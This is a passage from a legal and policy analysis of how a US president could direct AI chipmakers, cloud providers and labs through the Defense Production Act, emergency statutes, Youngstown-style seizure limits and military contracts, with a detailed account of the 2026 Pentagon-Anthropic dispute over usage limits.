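The legal test for a priority order is easy to meet, since the president only has to consider the order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The test is stricter for controlling how a material is distributed across the civilian market. The president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without disrupting the civilian market badly enough to cause "appreciable hardship". The statute ties these findings to control of the civilian market,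 so a single order to one company would not need them, although the Congressional Research Service describes them as a condition for using Title I in general.

Advanced AI chips would probably pass the stricter test. But the president makes the findings that the test requires, so it would restrain a faction that held the presidency only if a court was willing to question those findings.

### What a company may refuse

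The Commerce Department runs the system for rated orders. Each rated order must carry a priority rating, a delivery date and a statement that the recipient must follow the department's rules. The two grades are DX and DO. DX orders are for a few programs of the highest urgency and go ahead of DO orders, which go ahead of unrated orders. This system is much simpler than the wartime scale, but the same inflation could occur if most of the Pentagon's AI contracts were rated DO.

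Unless a listed exception applies, a company must accept every rated order it receives and fill it regardless of what it has promised to others, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2003). It also may not discriminate against rated orders, for example by charging more for them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019) adds that an order for emergency preparedness can set its own deadline for a reply. If that deadline is only a few hours away, the company has little time to consult its board or other companies.

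Two of the exceptions could help an AI company. It may refuse a buyer who won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", and it may refuse to supply an item or service it does not normally provide. A lab could argue that its usage policy is one of its regular terms. But Rozenshtein points out that both exceptions apply "unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise". The department could remove them during a dispute, and the lab would then have to argue that the statute itself does not authorize the order.

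Willfully disobeying an order under the Act is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The fine is too small to deter Nvidia, but the prison term would presumably deter its executives. Companies that obey get the same protection against lawsuits over broken contracts that Congress gave manufacturers in 1942.

### How a rated order moves from one company to the next

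A company with a rated order must pass the rating on to its suppliers for whatever it needs to fill the order, a duty called flow-down. *Extension of priority ratings*, in the government's online collection of regulations (the eCFR), gives the example of a company with a rated order for a navigation system. The company must put the same rating on its order for the semiconductors it needs to build the system, and the semiconductor manufacturer must do the same with its own suppliers.

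Suppose the Pentagon places a rated order with a lab for a large amount of model use, and the lab, its cloud provider and the chip designer all have different owners. The numbers here are invented and measure compute by the number of chips needed to provide it.

| Company | What it needs | How it gets it | Who has to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | 100,000 chips' worth of compute | Uses 60,000 it already rents and sends the cloud provider a rated order for 40,000 | The lab's commercial customers |
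| Cloud provider | 40,000 chips' worth of capacity | Reassigns 25,000 from other tenants and sends the chip designer a rated order for 15,000 | Other tenants, perhaps including a rival lab |
| Chip designer | 15,000 new chips | Ships them out of the 50,000 it expects to deliver this quarter | Other cloud companies, which share the remaining 35,000 |

The Pentagon has changed what three companies do by dealing with only one of them. If a single company owned all three businesses, its chief executive would have instructed the cloud and chip divisions. Here the owners are separate, so the regulation obliges the cloud provider and chip designer to act, and the government can punish them if they refuse. Structural separation would therefore hardly slow the government down when it uses priority orders.

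Separate ownership would still make the order easier to notice, because anyone who receives a rated order can read on it that the work is for national defense, though not what the work is.

Flow-down does not bind suppliers outside the United States. The chip designer can decide which customer gets the chips that TSMC has made for it, but an American rating does not oblige TSMC's factories in Taiwan to make more, so the designer in the example still has only 50,000 chips to deliver. The rating does not bind ASML, TSMC's Dutch supplier, either. TSMC's plant in Arizona is subject to American law, but it also depends on foreign suppliers. The US government can ask its allies for help and put pressure on foreign companies in other ways, but the Defense Production Act mostly lets it change the order in which customers receive chips that already exist or are on their way.

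There is another obstacle to extending a rating from a cloud provider to a chip designer. A company may use a rating only for what the rated order requires, and under the Commerce rules it needs specific permission to use one to buy production equipment or expand its plant. Chips that a cloud provider installs and keeps for years might count as production equipment. If so, the rated order would cover the provider's existing capacity automatically, but the provider would need an official's approval to use the rating to buy chips from Nvidia. Officials who had planned the order could easily give that approval.

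Priority orders are also expensive, because the government has to buy whatever it prioritizes. Hastings-Woodhouse's scenario, in which the president buys so much compute that nobody else can train a frontier model, would require contracts on the scale of the labs' own commitments. The government would have to use allocation to keep compute from other labs without buying all of it.

### Allocation since the Korean War

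During the Korean War, the government used Title I of the Act to divide aluminum, copper and other scarce materials between military and civilian production. It has barely used this allocation power since, according to James Baker, a law professor and former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces. The main modern exception was the Covid-19 pandemic, when the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) allocated scarce medical supplies. FEMA later acknowledged that it may not have had enough trained staff to manage its use of the Act.

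The government does have procedures ready. Congress told agencies in 2009 to publish rules for priorities and allocation in both emergencies and normal times. The Commerce Department issued its version in the Federal Register's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014). These rules provide for three kinds of allocation order:

- A **set-aside** makes a company reserve capacity for rated orders that have not arrived yet. A cloud provider might have to keep a fifth of its chips free for the Pentagon.
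- A **directive** makes a company do something or stop doing it. A chip designer might have to suspend deliveries to certain customers.
- An **allotment** sets the most that anyone may use for a particular purpose. A lab might get enough compute to serve its customers but not enough to train its next model.

An allotment resembles how the Controlled Materials Plan handled steel, and a directive could work like the limitation orders that stopped civilian car production. An office that issued all three kinds of order to Nvidia, the large cloud providers and the labs would have most of what it needed to run them under one plan. The department's rules treat allocation as a fallback for when priority orders are not enough or would do too much damage to the economy. The department set these limits itself, so a president could have them changed.

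Courts have had few chances to interpret this power because the government has so rarely used it. An AI company that challenged an allocation order could argue that Congress never meant a law about materials such as copper to govern who may train a language model. The government could reply that Congress included services and facilities as well as materials, and let the president set the conditions. It is hard to tell who would win. The lack of precedent helps the government in one way, because a company's lawyers could not assure it that disobeying was safe.

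### Three demands on Anthropic

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act if Anthropic did not accept the Pentagon's contract terms by that Friday. In an analysis published the next day, Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued that the Act supports some of the demands the government might make much better than others.

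The government could use an ordinary priority order to make Anthropic serve the Pentagon before other customers with its existing models. Anthropic would have almost no case against such an order, but the dispute between them was never about how quickly the Pentagon got answers.

**Existing models without usage limits.** Anthropic's contract prohibited uses such as mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, while Hegseth wanted every AI contract to allow "any lawful use". The government could argue that the model's weights and abilities would stay the same and only the terms of sale would change. If that is right, it could rely on its power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president sets. Anthropic could answer that the limits are part of the service and that it sells no version without them. On that view, it would be refusing to supply a new product, and the Commerce rules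 normally allow such a refusal.

Whether officials may force a company to make a new product is disputed. Baker reports that FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security think they may. He disagrees, because if Congress had meant to create such a power, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". Courts have also become more skeptical of agencies that claim vast powers from ambiguous statutes. Charlie Bullock of LawAI thinks neither side's argument is "a slam dunk", but Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation clause arguably favors the government. On the wording alone, that seems right, because a usage policy looks more like a condition of sale than a different product.

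The government has a weaker case for demanding a retrained model. Claude also refuses some requests because of how Anthropic trained it, and a model retrained to comply looks much more like a new product. The Act's definition of services would help the government, though, because it includes the development of a critical technology item.

The closest comparison is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused the government's request, concluding that Congress had chosen not to grant that authority. The government would start from a stronger position under the Defense Production Act, which creates a general power to compel production, than the FBI did under the All Writs Act, which only fills gaps in court procedure. Anthropic could also object under the First Amendment, because if training a model involves editorial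 choices, forced retraining might compel the company to express values it rejects. The Supreme Court accepted in 2024 that some algorithmic curation is protected speech, but several justices doubted how far that protection extends.

Bullock thinks a lab that received a formal order would most likely comply under protest, because of the criminal penalties, and immediately ask a court to block the order. Courts can sometimes block an order within days, but by then the government might already have obtained priority access or the removal of contract terms. Retraining takes longer, so a court would have more time to stop it.

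Hegseth's threat could have worked without a win in court. Baker writes that "the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage" in some cases, and other leading labs had reportedly already agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. Anthropic still refused, and it went to court over a different measure, a supply-chain-risk designation, which bars a company's products from certain government systems and contracts. The designation is hard to reconcile with the earlier threat, since officials had described the same technology as both too risky to buy and essential.

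Officials might also avoid the argument over what Anthropic sells. If they were already allocating compute, they could give more to labs that accepted "any lawful use" than to labs that did not. The War Production Board used its control of metal in this way to enforce a labor policy. A court might ask what the condition had to do with national defense, but the government would no longer need to show that Claude without limits was an existing product. Anthropic would also have to fight an order over compute it rents from other companies, which might prefer to comply.

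### Information and money

President Biden's use of the Act in 2023 was much milder. His executive order on AI required developers to report on their training runs, their safety tests and how they protected model weights. It relied on Title VII, which lets the president collect whatever information he needs to administer the Act. Companies did not have to change any product or give any customer priority. Republicans still called this use of the Act overreach, and President Trump later rescinded the order.

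The precedent makes it harder for a lab to argue that the Act does not apply to AI, but it does not establish that officials may direct what a lab makes. Reporting could also support stronger measures such as rationing compute, which requires knowing who has it. The wartime allocation plans began with forms on which companies listed their orders and stocks. The Act requires officials to keep most of the reported information confidential, and the maximum fine for withholding information is $10,000.

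Title III lets the government offer companies loans, loan guarantees, purchase commitments and subsidies to expand production, which gives them a reason to cooperate without being ordered to. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for work under the Act since the 2020 fiscal year, and the Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion for 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service. The request covers items such as missiles, chemicals and minerals. Even if officials spent the full request on AI, it would cover less than half of what Anthropic owes in its most expensive year. It could still matter a great deal to a smaller chipmaker or a company building a single data center.

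Title III purchases or subsidies that total more than $50 million to fix one shortage normally need an act of Congress. The president can waive this requirement in a national emergency, or if he decides that a shortage would severely harm national defense. Presidents have done so fairly regularly, including Biden in 2023 and Trump in several decisions on energy in April 2026. The money can go only to "domestic sources", which means businesses in the United States or Canada and, in some circumstances, Australia or the United Kingdom. The government therefore cannot use Title III to pay for a new TSMC factory in Taiwan. It also cannot use Title I to command the factories TSMC already has there.

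### Voluntary agreements between competitors

Section 708, part of Title VII, lets competing companies plan and act together under a government sponsor through voluntary agreements. For example, if the government wanted Google, Amazon and Microsoft to decide together which data centers should train a military model and which should keep serving the public, they could do so under such an agreement. Coordination like this would normally risk violating antitrust law. If someone later sues or prosecutes the companies under that law, they can use the agreement as a defense. They have to show that they followed the agreement and its rules, and the defense fails if their purpose was to break antitrust law. A company may also have a defense if carrying out the agreement in an emergency makes it break a contract.

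The process has several safeguards:

- The president or a delegate must first find that conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to national defense or its preparedness programs.
- The sponsoring agency must have rules for such agreements, which the Attorney General approves after consulting the chair of the Federal Trade Commission.
- The Attorney General must find that no less anticompetitive agreement would reasonably achieve the purpose, and must publish that finding.
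- Government officials attend and record the meetings, which are open to interested people unless there is a legal reason to close them.
- Agreements expire after five years unless officials renew them.

President Trump took the first of these steps for munitions in June 2026. In the Federal Register's *Presidential Determination and Delegation of Authority Under Section 708* (2026), he cited limited production capacity and fragile supply chains and authorized Hegseth to seek agreements with industry. A Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*, lists solid rocket motors, igniters and guidance systems among the worst bottlenecks. The California television station KEYT reports that one section cited in the order calls for an advisory committee. The determination did not concern AI, but a president who saw a compute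 shortage as a similar threat could make the same kind of finding.

A voluntary agreement under Section 708 is the closest thing in current law to the coordinating office that could replace a common owner. It resembles the wartime arrangement under which oil companies jointly planned production with the Justice Department's consent. Title VII also lets the government call up a reserve of industry executives, much like the executives on loan who ran the War Production Board. Structural separation would not prevent any of this, and it might make officials more likely to use Section 708, because separate companies, unlike divisions of one company, need permission to coordinate.

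The safeguards protect competition better than they protect against an abusive government. The president, the Attorney General and the sponsoring agency are all in the executive branch, so a faction that controlled the presidency could appoint people who would sign the necessary findings. Publication is probably the most useful safeguard, because Congress, the press and companies outside the agreement would learn that something is happening. Participation is also legally voluntary, but a company that knows about Title I may not feel entirely free to decline.

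Section 708 also gives an antitrust defense to companies that join a government plan. That defense does not cover companies that meet to agree on a common refusal, as some Google and OpenAI staff wanted their employers to do in February.

### The Act's expiry date

As of early December 2026, the Defense Production Act is still in force, but most of it expires on December 11. The expiry date had been September 30 until a stopgap spending law extended it. The stopgap became law on September 2, according to *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (Smith, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) had contained the same new date a month earlier.

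Congress will most likely pass another short extension of the Act. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reports that lawmakers expect a further stopgap to fund the government into February or March. That stopgap would renew the Act only if Congress included a section like the one in September's law. A bill pending in the House would extend the Act to 2031 and narrow Title I. In June, the House Rules Committee (2026) received a proposal to add a similar rewrite to the annual defense bill.

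The Act's expiry date is a weak restraint on a government that misuses these powers. Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times since 1950, usually as part of a much larger law that few members want to block. The Act has lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years, for about ten months from October 1990 and again in October and November 2025, and Congress revived it both times. The deadline would be an obstacle only if a majority in one chamber were alarmed enough to let the larger law fail, or if officials needed the powers during a lapse.

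If Congress does nothing by December 11, the president will lose the power to issue new rated orders and allocate compute under the Act. He will still be able to bring competing AI companies together under a government plan, with a defense against antitrust claims. The Congressional Research Service lists the voluntary-agreement provision that allows this among those exempt from the sunset clause.

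## Other presidential directives and the constitutional limits on seizure

If Congress lets the Defense Production Act lapse on December 11, the president can still use other laws that cover parts of the AI supply chain, though none covers chips, data centers and models together. Officials can also pressure companies without using a statute. Courts are the main limit on both, and the leading case involved the steel industry.

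### Laws that reach one layer at a time

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the broadest of these laws. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mostly from abroad. He may then block, regulate, compel or prohibit dealings in any property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, as Chief Justice John Roberts explains in the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026).

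The foreign-interest condition is easier to meet than it sounds. SoftBank's stake gives a Japanese company an interest in OpenAI, and TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. A president who blamed China for stealing model weights might order a cloud provider to stop serving certain customers. Making a lab build something would be harder under IEEPA, which presidents have mostly used for sanctions. The law lets a president confiscate property only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only from foreigners. Congress also exempted "informational materials", and judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's restrictions on TikTok. A lab could argue that the exemption also covers what its models write.

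Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, now section 606 of Title 47 of the U.S. Code, lets the president close facilities for wire communication or put them under a government department once he proclaims a war or a threat of war. This power ends no later than six months after the war or threat does. For radio, a lesser national emergency is enough. The law's definition of wire communication includes related facilities and services, so government lawyers might argue that it covers data centers, although no president has tried this. Even if they were right, officials could not use section 706 to decide what a lab trains there.

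Two other laws let the government seize factories. The first is section 4882 of Title 10, *Industrial Mobilization*, cited in older references as section 2538, which applies "in time of war or when war is imminent". The president can order products from any company that makes or could make them, and the company must put his order first. If it refuses, he can seize the plant and have the government run it, paying a fair rent. Disobedience also carries a prison term of up to three years.

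The exception for products a company does not normally supply might help Anthropic against a rated order. It would be much weaker here because of the words "capable of being produced", since Anthropic is clearly capable of training a Claude without usage limits. Anthropic could reply that Congress was thinking of factories, not software.

The Selective Service Act of 1948 contains a similar power, now section 3816 of Title 50, which does not require a war. The president can place an order under it after determining that national security calls for prompt delivery of articles or materials that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic energy program. If a chip factory in Arizona refused such an order, the government could take it over. But Nvidia has no large chip factories to seize, and rented compute is hard to describe as an article or a material.

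### A share of revenue for an export license

The government can require export licenses for chips without declaring an emergency. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department decides which chips need a license, for which countries and on what conditions. It cannot use this law to tell Nvidia which American customer to serve first. But a license to sell in a large foreign market is worth billions of dollars, so officials can ask for something in return.

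In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China in exchange for export licenses, which the administration had begun requiring only that April. The legal basis for the payments was doubtful because the 2018 law bars fees for license applications and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, a ban the U.S. Supreme Court noted in 2026 while deciding a different question. But the deal let both companies back into a market they had lost, so they had little reason to sue. By agreeing to it, they gave the government money it probably could not have legally demanded.

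### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The companies promised internal safety controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to review the findings, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open whether the promises will later become law.

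The accord had no timetable until the companies met the administration's AI task force in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed on. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire its auditor and announce a schedule for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to convene its board committee. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

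None of this gives the government even priority access to anyone's products. The task force may matter more than the promises, because its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and it now negotiates with a chip designer, several labs and two companies that rent out compute. It is still far from being a coordinating office. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the three largest cloud providers, did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to the accord.

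The companies had several reasons to accept the accord, which they largely wrote themselves, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had the idea and circulated a draft, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped gather support. The companies also received Trump's support in return. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that he backed the rapid construction of data centers despite local objections. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The same day, the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’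 executive order and industry accord*.

Fear may also have played a part. Anthropic signed seven months after the Pentagon had punished it for refusing contract terms, though there is no public evidence that one led to the other. The accord is weak evidence of how companies would respond to a demand for their compute, because signing it required so little of them. Nvidia and AMD gave up more in 2025, but they gained a market. The owner of a data center would gain much less from an order to clear it.

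An informal arrangement is also harder for outsiders to check than an order based on a statute. In September, AI policy advocates asked Trump to publish the framework behind his June order on early government access to new models. They objected in their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that the process was confidential.

### Truman and the steel mills

On the evening of April 8, 1952, President Truman put most of the country's steel companies under one official. He ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of the mills and keep them running. The United States was fighting in Korea, and the steelworkers' union had called a national strike for just after midnight.

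The order changed little inside the companies. Sawyer told their presidents to stay on as operating managers for the government. The companies could keep paying dividends, and Sawyer was to return the mills once he no longer needed them. The order put separately owned companies under one direction, although all were in the same industry.

Truman had chosen not to use three statutes. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 would have let him send the strikers back to work for 80 days, but Congress had passed it over his veto and many people saw it as hostile to unions, as Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* explains. The other two, the Defense Production Act and the Selective Service Act, allowed seizures. The Defense Production Act still contained its power to requisition property, which the government's lawyers called "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming".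 The government admitted that it had not met the conditions of either seizure law and argued instead that a president has inherent power to prevent a national catastrophe.

The companies obeyed under protest and sued. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Truman, six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that a president's power to issue such an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No statute authorized the seizure, and in 1947 Congress had rejected an amendment that would have allowed seizures to stop strikes. Black also rejected the argument that the president's powers as commander in chief extended to seizing factories at home. He wrote that keeping labor disputes from stopping production was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities."

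Truman returned the mills, and the workers went on strike for 53 days. The decision limits presidents who act without Congress but does not limit Congress itself. Black accepted that Congress can authorize taking private property for public use if the government pays for it.

### One order for a chipmaker, a cloud provider and a lab

Lawyers now rely less on Black's opinion than on a separate one by Justice Robert Jackson. As Roosevelt's attorney general, Jackson had defended the seizure of an aircraft plant in 1941. Broad and undefined presidential powers, wrote Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, have "both practical advantages and grave dangers". His test, which Open Casebook's *Youngstown v. Sawyer (1952)* summarizes, has three categories:

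1. Congress has authorized the action, and the president's power is at its greatest.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, which leaves the president in a "zone of twilight" where the outcome depends heavily on circumstances.
3. The president acts against the will of Congress, express or implied, and can rely only on powers the Constitution gives to him alone.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category, because Congress had already provided other ways to deal with the problem.

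If a president cited a Chinese breakthrough and signed one order covering Nvidia, Amazon and Anthropic, while the Defense Production Act was in force and war was not imminent, a court would probably judge each part of the order separately.

| Part of the order | Best support in a statute | Likely category |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia must deliver its next chips to Amazon first | Title I of the Defense Production Act | First |
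| Amazon must clear several data centers for a military project | Title I's power to allocate services and facilities, which nobody has tested on compute | Probably first |
| Anthropic must retrain Claude without its usual limits | Title I, on a disputed reading | First if the reading is right, otherwise second or third |
| One official takes over the management of all three companies | None that covers all three | Third |

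The last part looks most like Truman's order and would probably fail. The requisition power in the Defense Production Act has expired, and Congress never replaced it with a general one. An expired law is weaker evidence of what Congress wants than its 1947 vote, but the companies could still cite *Youngstown*.

Careful officials would therefore leave out the takeover, since the first two parts would already give them the chips and the data centers. *Youngstown* protects companies well against open seizure but much less against an order that relies on a broad statute. If the Defense Production Act had lapsed, even the first two parts would move to the second category, or to the third if Congress had deliberately refused to renew it.

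### The tariff ruling of 2026

Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to be clear when it gives the executive a power of vast economic or political importance, so they do not read vague words in a statute as granting one. The Supreme Court's tariff ruling of February 20, 2026, is the latest guide to how the doctrine applies in an emergency.

Trump had used IEEPA to impose tariffs of at least 10 percent on imports from almost every trading partner. The Court held, again six to three, that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains that the six justices in the majority disagreed about the doctrine. Roberts and two others relied on it, while Elena Kagan and two others thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. Roberts's group also said the doctrine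 applies to emergency laws, quoting Jackson's remark in *Youngstown* that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Only three justices joined that part of the opinion, so lower courts do not have to follow it.

An AI company could cite the IEEPA tariff ruling to challenge an order rationing compute. Roberts found it telling that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in half a century. Similarly, no president has ever used the Defense Production Act to decide who may train a model. But tariffs are taxes, which the Constitution assigns to Congress, whereas the Defense Production Act is meant for directing production for national defense. The Court also contrasted IEEPA with an older trade law that lets the president take whatever action "he deems necessary" to adjust imports, and Title I of the Defense Production Act contains very similar words. On balance, an order to allocate compute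 seems more likely to survive than an order to retrain a model.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect the doctrine to require new legislation before agencies can license AI models. But they are writing about permanent regulation, and they allow that existing emergency law might let the government restrict dangerous AI in a true emergency.

Officials who lose the use of one statute in court may simply turn to another. The administration imposed replacement tariffs under a different law within hours of the ruling, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. That law caps tariffs at 15 percent and limits them to 150 days, so it gave the president a much narrower power than the one he lost.

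### Retraining and free speech

The First Amendment objection to forced retraining depends on whether the values a company trains into a model count as expression. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) write in *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* that those values arguably do.

No court has settled whether the First Amendment protects AI models. Mark and Scher think it probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They rely partly on *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a 1990s case about a researcher who needed a license to publish an encryption program. The trial court treated his software as speech. Mark and Scher say that the appeals court did not extend this to object code, the machine-readable version, and that the case never reached the Supreme Court.

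Like object code, weights can't be read as a message, so an order to hand over an existing copy of Claude would raise only a weak speech claim. An order to retrain Claude would raise a stronger one, because officials would be overruling decisions that people at Anthropic made about what Claude should say, some of which they have published. The company could still lose if a judge accepted that national security required the change. Anthropic's lawsuit of March 2026 may not settle the question, since its speech claim is about retaliation and nobody had forced the company to retrain anything.

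### How quickly courts act

Truman's order took effect within hours. A judge blocked it 22 days later, but an appeals court suspended that ruling the same day. The government kept the mills until the Supreme Court decided the case on the 55th day, which is very fast for such an important case.

The tariffs lasted far longer. Trump announced the worldwide ones on April 2, 2025, and the Supreme Court struck them down almost eleven months later. Lower courts had ruled against him but paused their decisions during the appeals. By the end, the government had collected more than $130 billion under IEEPA.

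Officials could copy a model's weights in hours or days once a company gave them access, and reassign a data center in weeks, by jhallard's estimate. A faction that seized compute ten weeks before an election would lose it two weeks before the vote if the courts moved as fast as they did in 1952. At the pace of the tariff case, the ruling would come about eight months after the election. A judge could order officials to return the weights, but could not undo what they had already done with the model. The ruling would work only if officials obeyed it, as Truman did.

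Courts can rule on a seizure only if someone sues. Five small businesses and 12 states won the tariff case, and the steel companies sued Truman while they were carrying out his orders. A separately owned lab that lost its compute could also sue, even if its cloud provider preferred not to. But if the provider had privately agreed to do what officials wanted, the lab might know only that its capacity was late, and it would struggle to prove in court that the government was responsible.

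## Military contracts and blacklisting as instruments of control

Officials who order an AI company to do something may have to defend the order in court. If the company agrees to the same thing in a contract, a judge usually has nothing to review. The Pentagon can offer every company the same terms, buy from those that accept and drop those that refuse. In 2026 it also tried to stop its other suppliers from doing any business with Anthropic.

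### What a military buyer can ask for

A government can make competing companies behave alike, without any coordination between them, by putting the same term in all their contracts. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to include an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. The term removes the vendor's own limits on how the government uses its product. If five labs sign it, officials can use all five models for the same operation as long as the government's own lawyers consider it legal. The labs still decide which models to train and who else may buy them.

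Secret work also ties separately owned labs and cloud providers together in systems the government controls. A model can run on classified networks only on computers the government has approved, and few companies have them. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share the Pentagon's main cloud contract. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new version before deploying it. After that, Anthropic cannot alter the model, shut it down or see what anyone asks it.

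The government also decides which companies and people may do classified work, because it grants security clearances. Anthropic's clearance took 18 months of vetting. Some people work for both industry and the military. In June 2025 the Army Reserve made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels, including Meta's chief technology officer and OpenAI's chief product officer. They resemble the executives whom companies lent to the War Production Board, but they advise the Army rather than run an agency that can give orders to industry.

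The Pentagon could also reserve compute by contract. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends agreements with cloud providers that would give the Pentagon priority access to computing resources in a national emergency. Such access would be the first step of control. The agreements would remain binding if the Defense Production Act lapsed, but only on providers that chose to sign them.

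A cloud provider's customers would have no say in whether it signs a military contract. Suppose a provider has 500,000 chips, rents 300,000 of them to a lab that has refused every military contract, and has promised the Pentagon 250,000 in an emergency. The lab would then lose at least 50,000 chips in an emergency, even if the provider first took back every chip rented to other customers. The lab could sue the provider for breach of contract, unless their agreement made an exception for emergencies or the provider was filling a rated order.

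An exclusive procurement contract would go further by requiring a supplier to sell a product, or everything it makes, only to the government, as arms manufacturers do with some weapons. No frontier lab is publicly known to have signed one. The closest example is Claude Gov, which Anthropic makes for government users, but the company sells other versions of Claude to everybody else. A lab with billions in commercial revenue would want an enormous payment to give up that revenue.

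### Anthropic's two limits

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling that summer. By January 2026, Anthropic's rules for military customers were looser than its commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Pentagon security officials had cleared the company with both prohibitions in place.

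The disagreement began in the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. He told Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also thought a promise to obey the law would not be enough, because AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

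Two episodes seem to have made officials more suspicious. Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. Then an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes press reports that the operation was the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but Michael wrote that the incident had raised concern that the company might disable its software.

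On February 24, Hegseth told Amodei in person that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", but that the Pentagon had many other vendors and would not give any of them a veto. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26.

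At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for agencies like the Pentagon to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He made the designation formal on March 3 under two laws.

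Negotiations continued anyway. On March 4, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei updated contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." No agreement followed. That week the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all Pentagon systems within 180 days.

### The companies that signed

OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The contract language it published allows the models to be used for all lawful purposes, but bars them from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon could therefore loosen that limit by changing its own policy. After public criticism, OpenAI added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said it would run the models only in the cloud,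 with its own safety systems, and keep cleared staff involved.

These arrangements could give OpenAI more practical influence than Anthropic had, because Anthropic's limits were promises that it had no technical way to enforce. But in a memo to staff that The Information published, Amodei dismissed the agreement's "safety layer" as "safety theater". OpenAI's safeguards would matter most if its staff could detect and stop a prohibited use, but outsiders cannot check whether they can. The Pentagon may have found OpenAI's limits easier to accept because they mostly repeat existing law and policy and so left the final decision with the government.

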